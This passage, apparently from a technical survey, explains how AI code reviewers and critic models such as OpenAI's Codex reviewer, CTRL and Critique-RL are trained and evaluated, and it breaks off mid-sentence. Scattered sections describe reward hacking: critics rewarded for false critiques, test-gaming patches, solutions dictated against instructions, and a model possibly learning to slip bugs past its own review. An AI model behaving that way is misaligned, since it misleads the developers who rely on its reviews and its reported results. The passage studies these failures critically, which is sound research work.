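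Beck and colleagues' result offers another possible explanation for how contractors used CriticGPT's drafts. Keeping or deleting a comment takes little effort, but adding one requires finding and describing a bug. The result also suggests that raters will probably let more false alarms through if they have to justify each comment they delete but not the ones they keep.

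## How OpenAI's deployed code reviewer limits false alarms

OpenAI paid contractors to read CriticGPT's comments, but developers can switch off a critic that wastes their time. When Trębacz and colleagues built a code reviewer for everyday use, they accepted somewhat more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms.

The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI trained the models behind Codex, including GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to review code as well as write it. The reviewer checks pull requests, which are proposed changes that other developers usually check before a project adopts them. By late November 2025, it was reviewing every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories.

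### What the reviewer adds to CriticGPT

Unlike CriticGPT, the Codex reviewer reasons before it answers, and it can open any file in the repository and run code. Most earlier review tools worked from little more than the diff, the list of lines that a change adds or removes.

A reviewer that can search the whole repository and run the code can catch more bugs and raise fewer false alarms at the same time, whereas making a reviewer stricter only trades one for the other. Suppose a change makes a function return nothing, instead of an empty list, when a search has no results. A function in another file may try to loop over the result and crash. A reviewer that sees only the diff has to guess whether such a function exists, but one with the whole repository can look for it, then run the code to confirm the crash.

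Trębacz and colleagues had software engineers judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more important problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved both results further. The researchers don't describe the training data or the reward, so it is unclear whether the training still used planted bugs.

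The internet company Cloudflare had similar trouble with diffs. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how its engineers pasted a diff into a rough prompt and got back invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

### When a comment is worth posting

OpenAI wants the reviewer to post comments whose expected benefit exceeds their expected cost:

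value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The developer has to check the comment whether or not it is right, so the cost of checking isn't multiplied by a probability. The last term covers any further damage from a false alarm, such as an unnecessary change to working code. Setting the value to zero gives the confidence above which a comment is worth posting:

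minimum confidence = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

OpenAI hasn't published values for these costs. The ones below are invented, and are in minutes of a developer's time.

| Problem | Saved if correct | Checking | False alarm | Post if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 60 | 5 | 15 | 27% |
| Smaller bug | 20 | 5 | 15 | 57% |
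| Serious bug that is hard to confirm | 60 | 30 | 15 | 60% |
| Typo in a code comment | 3 | 5 | 15 | Never |

At 40 percent confidence, a comment on the serious bug is worth 24 − 5 − 9 = 10 minutes. A comment on the smaller bug is worth 8 − 5 − 9 = −6 minutes at the same confidence, so it should not be posted. The rule excludes nitpicks as well as doubtful claims. The typo isn't worth mentioning even at 100 percent confidence, because checking the comment takes longer than the correction saves.

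The 27 percent threshold applies to the least certain comment that the reviewer posts. Most comments will be above it, so overall precision should be higher than 27 percent. But the threshold only works if the reviewer's confidence is accurate. If it assigns 60 percent confidence to comments that are right 20 percent of the time, it will post many that aren't worth reading.

Checking a comment can take longer than expected. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz recalled thinking that a comment on her code was wrong and discovering only after an hour that it was right. If a bug would waste an hour and the comment takes an hour to check, posting it saves no time, even at 100 percent confidence. A reviewer that runs the code and provides a failing test can make a comment worth posting at the same level of confidence, because the developer can check it faster.

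The right balance between false alarms and missed bugs also depends on the project, because a bug in a payment system can do far more harm than the same bug in a personal research notebook. Trębacz and colleagues call their own balance between precision and recall an "opinionated guess" and let teams change it through written instructions. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the reviewer by default reports only problems with the two highest priorities, P0 and P1. A team that wants typos reported can write in a file called `AGENTS.md` that they count as P1.

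### Why a checker used in training should be more sensitive

OpenAI also uses automated checks to assign rewards when training Codex to write code. For these checks, OpenAI prefers to catch as many mistakes as possible, even with more false alarms, because no developer has to read them and a missed bug may earn a reward and become more common. A checker used in training can also have extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the developer wanted.

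False alarms can still distort what the generator learns, but the damage depends on which outputs are wrongly rejected. Suppose the generator writes eight correct programs for the same task, and training uses GRPO. If the checker rejects all eight, their rewards are equal and the generator learns nothing from them. If it rejects a few at random, the errors add noise but don't consistently favour one style. If it rejects only programs that don't wrap every step in error handling, the generator will learn to add error handling everywhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn of this last problem, in which the generator learns "overly cautious or stylised outputs" that frustrate users.

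A single checker would therefore either raise too many false alarms for developers or be too lenient for training. OpenAI instead trains Codex to review code for developers as a separate task. However, the same underlying model still writes and reviews the code, so it may overlook the same mistakes in both roles. Training could also teach it to write code whose faults it doesn't notice when reviewing.

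Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the risk and say there is no direct way to measure it. As a proxy, they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in code written by Codex and in code written by people. They conclude that it is similarly effective on both.

### What OpenAI's usage figures show

The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in OpenAI's cloud service. Authors changed their code in response to 46 percent of these comments, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written pull requests. In October 2025 the system handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80 percent of reactions to its comments were positive.

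These figures are good signs that developers find the reviewer useful, and a very noisy reviewer would probably not achieve them. But they don't measure precision. An author may change correct code because a false alarm sounds convincing, or leave a real bug for later. Authors often make the changes with Codex's help, so sometimes one model has written the code, criticised it and revised it. The positive reactions come only from people who chose to react, and Trębacz's first reaction to the comment on her own code would have been wrong.

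The gap between 46 and 53 percent could mean that the reviewer raises more false alarms on Codex's code, or that authors care less about code they didn't write. Neither figure counts bugs that drew no comment, so neither would show whether Codex had learned to get bugs past its reviewer. A better comparison would also include how often the reviewer comments on human-written pull requests, but the researchers report that rate only for Codex's.

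OpenAI tested recall separately, using bugs in its own code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of them, even with only a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. This supports the idea that checking code can take less compute than writing it. However, the test leaves out every bug the earlier reviewer missed, so it probably overstates recall. It also doesn't show whether anything new the reviewer reports is a real bug or a false alarm.

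The reviewer consistently found more of the known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's. Its recall also fell faster on Codex's code when the researchers cut its thinking budget. A review with a small thinking budget is therefore least reliable on AI-written code, the kind that is growing fastest. Codex's bugs may be harder to find, or the model may miss the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code that it makes when writing it.

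OpenAI also reports that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix. That would be better evidence than reactions, but it gives no numbers and no comparison with similar teams that didn't use the reviewer.

Other companies' figures are also imperfect measures of false alarms. Cloudflare's system posts about 1.2 findings per review, partly because its prompts list what not to report. Engineers overrode it on only 0.6 percent of merge requests (another name for pull requests) in its first month. But they need an override only when the system blocks a change, and it approves most changes with minor warnings, so false alarms could be much more common than overrides.

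*The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026), by two developers of the coding agent OpenHands, defines precision as the share of suggestions that the pull request's author adopts, and gives a pull request without suggestions a perfect score. By this measure, the 64 percent of Codex's own pull requests on which its reviewer left no comments would each score 100 percent. The average across all of them would be about 81 percent, although authors acted on only 46 percent of the comments.

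### What independent studies found in 2026

Benchmarks from outside OpenAI confirm that Codex makes few comments, and give some idea of what it misses. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned 234 comments by human reviewers into automatic tests. Each test failed on the original code and passed once someone had fixed the problem. The researchers had a coding agent revise the code using each tool's review, then counted how many tests passed.

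Codex wrote 1.8 comments per pull request, and its reviews led to passes on 20.1 percent of the tests. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote 7.3 comments and reached 32.1 percent. That is about 15 passed tests per 100 comments for Codex and 6 for Claude Code.

All of Claude Code's lead came from tests that inspect the program's text. Some of these accept only a particular solution. One required a database field with no length limit, so a review that only suggested raising the limit failed. On the 42 tests that run the code and check what it does, Codex and Claude Code both scored 38.1 percent. The sample is small, but it suggests that Codex's silence hurts its performance less on bugs that change a program's behaviour than on questions of design.

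*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss. The study used 200 pull requests with 1,505 engineer-verified review comments, and a language model judged whether a tool's comments raised the same concerns.

| Tool and model | Comments | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 266 | 27.8% | 4.9% |
| OpenCodeReview with GPT-5.5 | 728 | 32.1% | 15.5% |
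| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,200 | 15.9% | 12.7% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,980 | 7.2% | 28.9% |

Codex wrote 1.3 comments per pull request, while Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote about 30, most of which matched nothing on the engineers' list. But OpenCodeReview used the same model as Codex and had higher precision and recall, so avoiding false alarms does not fully explain Codex's low recall. OpenCodeReview assigns a separate agent to each changed file, then filters out comments that the diff contradicts. It is the researchers' own tool, and several of them work for Alibaba, which released it, so someone else needs to confirm the result.

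The precision figures are probably too low for every tool. A comment counts as wrong if it doesn't match the engineers' list, even if it reports a real problem they overlooked. When Zhang and colleagues checked 92 comments from four tools by hand, they judged 84 percent useful, though they counted any valid suggestion for improvement, including what a busy developer might call a nitpick.

Studies of real projects have the opposite problem, because they record how developers responded to comments but not whether the comments were right. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 54.8 percent of Codex's 2,267 comments as resolved, compared with 67.2 percent for the coding tool Cursor and 72.9 percent for GitHub's Copilot.

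Codex's lower rate doesn't necessarily mean it was wrong more often. Nearly 89 percent of its resolved comments concerned faulty behaviour, compared with 18 percent of Copilot's. Copilot's comments more often suggested documentation or another way to write the code. A developer can accept a wording change in seconds, but may need to investigate a reported bug. The researchers also read discussions in which developers had replied to Codex but left the comment unresolved. The suggestion was wrong in 12 of these, while in 17 the developer had accepted it without marking the comment resolved.

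*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure, counting a suggestion as adopted only if the developer's new code was closer to the suggested code than to the original. Across 300 projects, developers adopted 16.6 percent of AI suggestions and 56.5 percent of human ones. In a sample of unadopted AI suggestions, 28.7 percent were incorrect. In another 24 percent, the developer had fixed the problem differently, so the comment may have helped by pointing out the problem even though its suggested fix wasn't used. The study has no separate results for Codex.

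Zhong and colleagues also found that AI comments led to related changes more often on AI-written code (30.9 percent) than on human-written code (24.5 percent), the reverse of OpenAI's result. Only 928 of their review conversations involved AI reviewing AI-written code, and in most of those the agent was reviewing its own code. Such differences may depend heavily on the tools and projects involved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes field studies that used the same data set but reached opposite conclusions about how often projects accept AI-written changes.

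The most recent benchmark avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's recall test. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) built *CR-Bench-v2* from bugs that users reported in open-source projects, tracing each one to the pull request that introduced it. The test therefore includes bugs that the projects failed to catch before merging. The best system they tested in November 2026 found only about a third of the 584 bugs, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent. A pull request that passes an AI review without comment can easily contain a serious bug.

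### Rules written by the team

OpenAI's main update to the reviewer in 2026 deals with knowledge that isn't in the code. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The program still compiles, but another OpenAI service listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. The code marks the notification as experimental, so even a reviewer with the whole repository could reasonably think the change was safe.

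Teams can now write such requirements as review rules in `AGENTS.md`, and the reviewer cites the relevant rule in its comment. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer reported 98 percent of the rule violations it was required to report when it had these rules, and 58.3 percent without them. The tests also included safe changes that resembled violations, but Srikanth gives no false-alarm rate for them. He says broad rules easily created noise, and recommends a few narrow ones that state what the code's author may do instead. For example, with a rule against renaming anything, the reviewer would catch this bug but also flag every harmless renaming.

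The rules help the reviewer find problems that a team already knows to look for, but they help less with unexpected bugs. OpenAI still describes Codex as "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required human approvals.

Human reviewers have less and less time for that role. OpenAI's weekly number of pull requests more than doubled between late 2025 and July 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers in open-source AI research projects now leave fewer comments per line of changed code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for pull requests made with AI, and to 46 percent for the rest. Part of the decline may be harmless, if AI reviewers now catch the simple mistakes first. But Trębacz said that some developers had begun to treat the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to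 deploy. The posting rule makes that riskier, because the reviewer posts no comment either when it finds nothing or when it detects a possible bug but its confidence is too low to post.

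## How the CTRL critic learns from whether its advice fixes code

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic for getting programs fixed, a method they call CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). A generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 if it doesn't, without anyone rating the critique. CriticGPT, by contrast, learned from contractors' ratings, so its training favoured critiques that people liked.

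The idea goes back at least to 2023, when *RL4F* rewarded a small critic according to how closely GPT-3's revised answers matched reference answers. On one task, putting words in alphabetical order, GPT-3 at first got 63.7 percent of the lists right. Advice from a critic that had only imitated artificial examples lowered this to 38.9 percent. With advice from the critic trained by reinforcement learning, GPT-3 got 66.1 percent right, but it got 65.9 percent when simply told to improve its answer, so on this task the reward mainly taught the critic not to make answers worse.

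### Critiques written with the test results in view

Xie and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, as both the generator and the starting point for the critic. They trained only the critic, using 18,820 programming problems that came with tests.

The untrained model rarely wrote critiques that led to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning would have had little success to build on. The researchers therefore began by showing the model how each program had done in its tests. They turned the result into a hint:

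| Test result | Hint |
|---|---|
| Every test passes | The program is correct, so give brief positive feedback |
| Every test fails | The program is entirely wrong, so recommend a fresh start |
| Some tests pass | A test input, the expected output and the actual output |
| The program crashes | The code and the error message |

The researchers gave the model a hint for writing each critique, told it not to mention the hint, and discarded critiques that did. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the remaining critiques from the problem and program alone. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

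The critiques were useful when the critic had the hints. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, the generator solved 7.88 percent at the first attempt and 11.76 percent after revising with hinted critiques, and no revision made a correct program incorrect. With the raw test results and no critique, the generator reached only 8.97 percent, so having a model interpret the results made them more useful.

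Most of this improvement disappeared without the hints. With the fine-tuned critic, the generator reached 8.36 percent, the same as with the untrained model's critiques. The fine-tuned critic gave better verdicts, and its advice fixed more programs than the untrained model's, but it also broke 38 percent of the programs that had been correct.

### Rewarding the critique for the revision

In the second stage, the researchers trained the critic with GRPO. The critic wrote eight critiques of the same program, the generator produced one revision for each, and each critique's reward depended on its revision's test results.

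*ReCrit* (2026) points out that a reward for the final answer is the same whether the answer was repaired or was right all along. CTRL avoids this problem by comparing critiques within a group, all of the same program. If that program was already correct, every critique that leaves it intact earns the same reward, and only those that lead the generator to break it earn less.

The reward is still noisy because it depends on what the generator does with the advice. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), a study of web page generation, gives an example in which a critique correctly identified missing code that should have connected a control to its function. One revision based on that critique left the code out and failed, while another added it and passed. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) found that the solver in a system for mathematics problems ignored the critique in 48.8 percent of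 the cases where its first answer was wrong.

Suppose critique A gives the generator a 60 percent chance of a correct revision and critique B gives it a 30 percent chance. With one revision each, A earns the higher reward 42 percent of the time, B earns it 12 percent of the time, and they tie the other 46 percent. The critic needs many such comparisons to learn that A is better.

The reward also partly measures the generator's ability. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) gave smaller and larger models identical critiques of writing. The larger models followed the critiques more closely and improved their texts more. When the researchers used a larger critic with the same reviser, the critiques looked better on their own, but the revisions hardly improved on average. A critic trained on revisions therefore learns what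 helps a particular generator.

Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI had used for CriticGPT. PPO also trains a value network to predict the final reward while the critic is still writing. This is hard for critiques, because whether an opening sentence helps depends on the suggestions that follow and on the generator's response. The value network's predictions were unstable, so the researchers switched to GRPO, which doesn't need them. This problem may not affect every critic, since PPO worked best in the early experiments for RL4F. The reward there was a graded similarity score, which may be easier to predict than a pass or fail.

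### Repairs and harm over several rounds

A critic can also review the revised program, and the generator can revise it again. Xie and colleagues describe this process with a model in which an answer is either right or wrong. A right answer stays right with probability *k*, and a wrong one gets fixed with probability *f*. If a share *a* of answers is right, then:

share right after the next round = *a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

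Suppose 10 percent of answers start out right, *k* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3. After one round, 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36 percent are right. The share keeps rising until the number of answers that get fixed in each round equals the number that break:

long-run share right = *f* ÷ (*f* + 1 − *k*)

Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75 percent. The first and last rows of the table are Xie and colleagues' examples of strong and weak critics, and the middle rows mix the two.

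| Right answers that stay right | Wrong answers that get fixed | After one round | After two rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 36% | 51.6% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 34% | 43.6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 22.5% | 31.9% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 20.5% | 26.3% | 33.3% |

Breaking right answers more often hardly lowers accuracy after one round of revision, because few answers are right to begin with. Over many rounds, accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on the ratio between the chance of fixing a wrong answer and the chance of breaking a right one. Doubling the chance of breaking a right answer therefore lowers that limit exactly as much as halving the chance of fixing a wrong one.

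Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, use the same equations to show that another round of revision lowers accuracy on average if accuracy is already above the long-run share. The weak critic in the last row would lower a generator's accuracy from 50 to 42.5 percent.

Gao and colleagues saw a similar loss when they made a small model revise Python functions three times. The share of correct programs was 82.0 percent after the first revision, 67.3 percent after the second and 69.3 percent after the third. In 16 percent of the runs, the model produced a correct program and then lost it. The model received up-to-date test results rather than a critic's comments, and it had to make all three revisions even if the program already worked. A critic that can end the process by judging a program correct avoids some of this damage, if its verdicts are accurate.

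### How much CTRL improved the programs

The table gives the CodeContests results with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. "Fixed" is the share of all answers that were wrong on the first attempt but right in the final program, and "broken" is the share that went from right to wrong. The final accuracy is therefore the first-attempt accuracy of 7.88, plus the share fixed, minus the share broken.

| Source of critiques | Correct | Fixed | Broken |
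|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Fine-tuned critic | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| GPT-4o | 10.67% | 4.85% | 2.06% |
| CTRL, one round | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, two rounds | 14.18% | 7.27% | 0.97% |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 16.24% | 9.21% | 0.85% |

After one round of critiques from CTRL, the generator did as well as it had with the hinted critiques, although CTRL saw no test results. Reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned critic by 3.4 points, and nearly two thirds of that gain came from breaking fewer correct programs. Advice from CTRL and GPT-4o fixed about the same number of incorrect programs, but GPT-4o's advice broke more than twice as many correct ones.

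A critic can be unreliable even when few correct programs break after its advice, because the generator may ignore bad advice. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026), a model reviewed its own answers to 100 olympiad problems. It wrongly rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers but changed only three of them to wrong ones. In the other 15 cases, it ignored its own criticism and gave the same answer again. Ignored advice is unlikely to explain CTRL's result, because the same generator broke far more programs when it followed the fine-tuned critic.

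CTRL's first-round results imply that its advice fixes about 5 percent of wrong programs and breaks about 11 percent of correct ones. If those rates stayed constant, the two-state model would predict 17.8 percent correct after three rounds and 22 percent after five. The actual figures were 15.15 and 16.24 percent, probably because the easier repairs come first, leaving programs that the critic and generator can't fix together. The model helps show why breaking correct programs matters, but it overestimates the gains from repeated revision.

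Xie and colleagues' headline result, a relative improvement of up to 106.1 percent, comes from the five-round setting, where accuracy rose from 7.88 to 16.24 percent. The gain is large, but the comparison is between a single attempt and a process that can use six programs and five critiques. They report no results for having the generator try again without a critique, which was hard to beat in OpenAI's 2022 summary experiments.

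The gains were smaller on the other two sets of programming problems. After five rounds with CTRL, accuracy rose from 30.54 to 33.39 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent problems. MBPP+, a set of basic tasks, left less room for improvement because most programs were already correct, and revising them risked introducing errors. Accuracy there rose from 77.83 to 78.68 percent after five rounds with CTRL but fell to 74.60 percent after five rounds with GPT-4o's critiques.

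### Advising models it was not trained with

Xie and colleagues also had CTRL advise GPT-4o, which was much better at programming than the model CTRL was trained from. On CodeContests, CTRL's advice raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.61 percent to 23.03 after one round and 25.45 after five, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left it at 20.61. On LiveCodeBench, CTRL's advice helped GPT-4o less than GPT-4o's own critiques or those of the untrained Qwen model. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results matter mainly as early evidence that a weaker critic can sometimes help a stronger generator.

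Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, found the same with newer models. They also used GRPO, training a small model to advise a fixed one. On a tax calculation task, the advisor saw a first attempt before commenting, much like a critic. An untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8 to 52.0 percent, and training the advisor raised it to 76.8 percent. The trained advisor also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2 to 85.6 percent without further training.

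The tax test had only 25 examples, and the advisor had practised on 75 others of the same kind, so it may have learned the tax rules that models tend to get wrong rather than how to find errors in general. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a trained advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant benefit. Asawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini already knew anything the advisor could have learned there. They also found that when developers can change the generator's weights, training it directly works better than training an advisor for it. In a translation task, direct training raised the score from 31.2 to 42.4, while the advisor raised it to 39.0.

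### Passing the tests with poor advice

CTRL can review a program without tests, but it needs them for training. This limits the method to tasks with automatic checks, and it means the critic is rewarded only for what the tests cover. *EviACT* (2026), a study of automatic program repair, describes patches that pass a full set of tests because they hard-code the expected behaviour or handle only the case being tested. A critic that recommended such a patch would get the full reward.

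On LiveCodeBench, 16.61 percent of programs revised with CTRL's advice also ran out of time, compared with 10.54 percent of first attempts and 8.93 percent of programs revised with GPT-4o's critiques. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the revised solutions being more comprehensive. One critique they published suggests that the critic also sometimes recommends slower methods.

The problem in this example is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The generator's program counted the substrings that meet each condition and added the two totals, so it double-counted any substring that meets both. For the string "01" and *k* = 1, all three substrings meet both conditions, so the program returns six instead of three.

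CTRL's critique mentions the overlap but falsely claims that the program "does not consider every possible substring". It recommends checking every substring one by one, which would give the right count, and the revised program would pass if the test strings were short enough. But the original method was much faster and only needed to subtract the substrings it had counted twice. The critic could therefore have earned a full reward for a critique that was partly false and recommended a slower algorithm.

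The reward does not depend on whether a critique is true. One of the hints in the first stage even encourages critiques that identify no flaw, because it recommends a fresh start whenever a program fails every test. RL4F similarly warns that nothing in its training prevented critiques from drifting away from ordinary language, although they mostly remained intelligible.

CTRL's rule rewards accurate critiques more often than false ones, but it can still reward false ones because a coding agent can often fix the code in spite of them. In *CIVER* (2026), an agent tried to resolve 121 software issues. It resolved 61 percent without a review, 93 percent with an accurate review and 53 percent with a false one. CTRL's rule would therefore reward more than half of the false reviews. If a critic started out writing equal numbers of accurate and false reviews, about 36 percent of the rewarded ones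 would be false.

Kim and colleagues tried to reward only critiques that helped improve the text. A language model read the original text, the critique and the revision, and judged whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect improved. A critic trained this way led to better writing than critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision or the critique alone. The method uses a model's judgement instead of tests, and that judgement can also be wrong. *Critique-RL* adds a separate reward for the critic's verdict, because critics rewarded only for revisions became too cautious or too aggressive.

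### Advice that gives away the solution

A critic could also earn its reward by solving the problem and dictating the answer. CTRL's prompt includes the instruction "Do NOT provide direct solutions", but the reward doesn't enforce it. One published critique concerns a program that has to decide whether a circle of numbers can exist, given which neighbours are equal. The critic correctly identifies that the program mishandles the point where the circle closes. It then recommends the union-find data structure and explains step by step how to use it, leaving the generator little to do except write the code.

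That may not bother a developer who only wants a working program. It matters more if people are supposed to learn from the critique what was wrong, or if developers want a critic whose skill goes beyond solving the problem.

Xie and colleagues didn't measure how much of CTRL's improvement came from dictated solutions, and their other results are mixed evidence. Programs revised with CTRL's critiques resembled the originals less than programs revised with the untrained model's critiques, with average similarity scores of 0.31 and 0.48 out of 1. The researchers think this is because CTRL recommends major changes when they are needed, but a critic that dictated new solutions would have the same effect. However, CTRL also helped GPT-4o on CodeContests, where GPT-4o solved more than twice as many problems as the model CTRL was built from. That would be surprising if CTRL could only pass on its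 own solutions, although it may have been able to solve some problems that GPT-4o couldn't.

Training can push a model toward revealing answers. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026), an optimizer improved the guidelines for a model that writes prompts. Without a constraint, the optimizer drifted toward guidelines that enforced the reference answer, even when the initial prompts did not. The researchers added a penalty for overlap between prompt and answer, which catches copied answers but misses paraphrased ones. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) instead measures how much more predictable the correct answer becomes after a model reads the rewritten question. In its example, this caught all three paraphrased leaks. But this measure would be harder to use on code critiques, because a good explanation of a bug should also make the correct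 program more predictable.

Training AI tutors raises the same problem, since a tutor rewarded for its student's right answers can simply supply them. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) adds a reward for teaching quality to counter this. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) is stricter, requiring that everything the tutor says be true and that it not give away the solution or leave the student only a trivial step. These conditions would address both weaknesses of CTRL's reward, but a language model checks them, so a tutor could still learn to write false claims or disguised solutions that the checker misses.

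## Rewarding critics for correct verdicts and usable advice

A CTRL critique includes a verdict on the program, but the critic's reward depends only on whether the revised program passes its tests. The critic can therefore be rewarded for a wrong verdict, as when it rejects a correct program and the generator ignores the critique. It can also get no reward for a correct verdict, if the generator can't repair the program it rejected. *Critique-RL*, an October 2025 paper from Fudan University and ByteDance, showed how rewards like this distort a critic's verdicts and added a second reward to correct the problem.

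### How a critic becomes too cautious or too harsh

The researchers trained a critic on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and kept the generator fixed. They tried three rewards, each based on the generator's first and revised answers:

| First answer | Revised answer | Revision reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
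| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The revision and improvement rewards both made the critic too cautious. The generator turned fewer of its correct answers into wrong ones, but it didn't fix many more of its wrong answers. The two rewards have similar effects because subtracting the first answer's score doesn't change which critique of that answer earns the highest reward.

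The correction reward made the critic too harsh. The generator fixed more wrong answers, but it kept turning right ones into wrong ones. With all three rewards, the critic's verdicts improved on either right answers or wrong answers and got worse on the other kind.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the generator leaves an answer alone if the critic approves it. If the critic objects, the generator repairs 10 percent of wrong answers and spoils 30 percent of right ones. With the revision reward, objecting raises the critic's expected reward only if the answer is more than 75 percent likely to be wrong, so the critic does better to approve many answers that are probably wrong. The correction reward falls by only 0.2 when a right answer is spoiled, which lowers that threshold to 37.5 percent and makes it better for the critic to reject many answers that are probably right.

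### Verdicts first, then advice

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages:

stage 1 reward = 1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0

stage 2 reward = (1 if the revised answer is right, otherwise 0) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0)

Both stages also include a penalty, the KL divergence, which grows as the critic's word probabilities move away from those of an earlier version. In stage 2, that version is the critic from the end of stage 1, so the penalty helps the critic keep its skill at verdicts while it learns to give better advice.

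The weight β₁ determines how much a correct verdict is worth if the revision fails. The paper gives it as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so a correct verdict would be worth either a fifth or nine-tenths as much as a successful revision. The researchers found that the value made little difference on GSM8K.

The verdict reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons, so a critic that rejects a wrong solution because of an invented mistake still gets full credit in stage 1. Other developers address this weakness by having a second model check the critic's claims.

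The table shows results with 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers trained the "revision reward only" critic with CTRL's method.

| | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no critic | 45.74% | 75.66% | 63.39% |
| Right answers, revision reward only | 53.86% | 81.35% | 64.96% |
| Right answers, Critique-RL | 58.40% | 87.72% | 65.75% |
| Correct verdicts, revision reward only | 71.42% | 83.44% | 71.66% |
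| Correct verdicts, Critique-RL | 85.20% | 90.43% | 78.09% |

On MATH, the critic's verdicts became 14 points more accurate, but the accuracy of the final answers rose by less than 5 points, since recognising a wrong answer only helps if the generator can fix it. The advice seems to have improved too, because when the researchers told the critics which answers were wrong, so that verdicts no longer mattered, Critique-RL's critic still led to the best revisions.

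The critic also did better than extra sampling, a comparison that was missing for CTRL. On MATH, the most common of 12 answers from a directly trained generator was right 56.75 percent of the time. A generator without that training reached 58.40 percent with one answer, one critique and one revision. A generator trained to correct itself reached 56.52 percent, so the advantage of a separate critic was fairly small.

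A critic can become very cautious about rejecting answers to harder questions. On TheoremQA, which covers university-level mathematics, physics and finance, a 72-billion-parameter generator got 21.38 percent of its first answers right. The critic trained only on revisions gave correct verdicts 21.13 percent of the time, about what it would have scored by approving every answer. Critique-RL's critic reached 46.63 percent, which is much higher but still below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

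### Removing the verdict reward

The researchers tested whether stage 2 still needed the verdict reward by removing it for a 3-billion-parameter critic. On MATH, correct verdicts fell from 82.8 to 77.7 percent and correct answers from 48.6 to 47.3 percent. On AQuA, correct verdicts fell from 69.9 to 61.6 percent and correct answers from 56.7 to 53.5 percent.

The effect on verdicts is clear, but the effect on answers is less certain. The AQuA percentages fit a 254-question test, so the difference there is about eight answers. The researchers also removed the penalty for drifting from the stage 1 critic, which may explain some of the loss.

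They also tried skipping stage 1, so the critic learned from both rewards from the start. The share of right answers fell by 1.0 point on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA, which is modest evidence that the order of training matters.

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, the October 2026 study of web page generation, tested the order on a different task. One model writes a page, criticises it and revises it, and training improves the model in all three roles. As critic, the model sees the page's code and a list of requirements, but no test results, and has to say which requirements the page meets. Its verdict score is:

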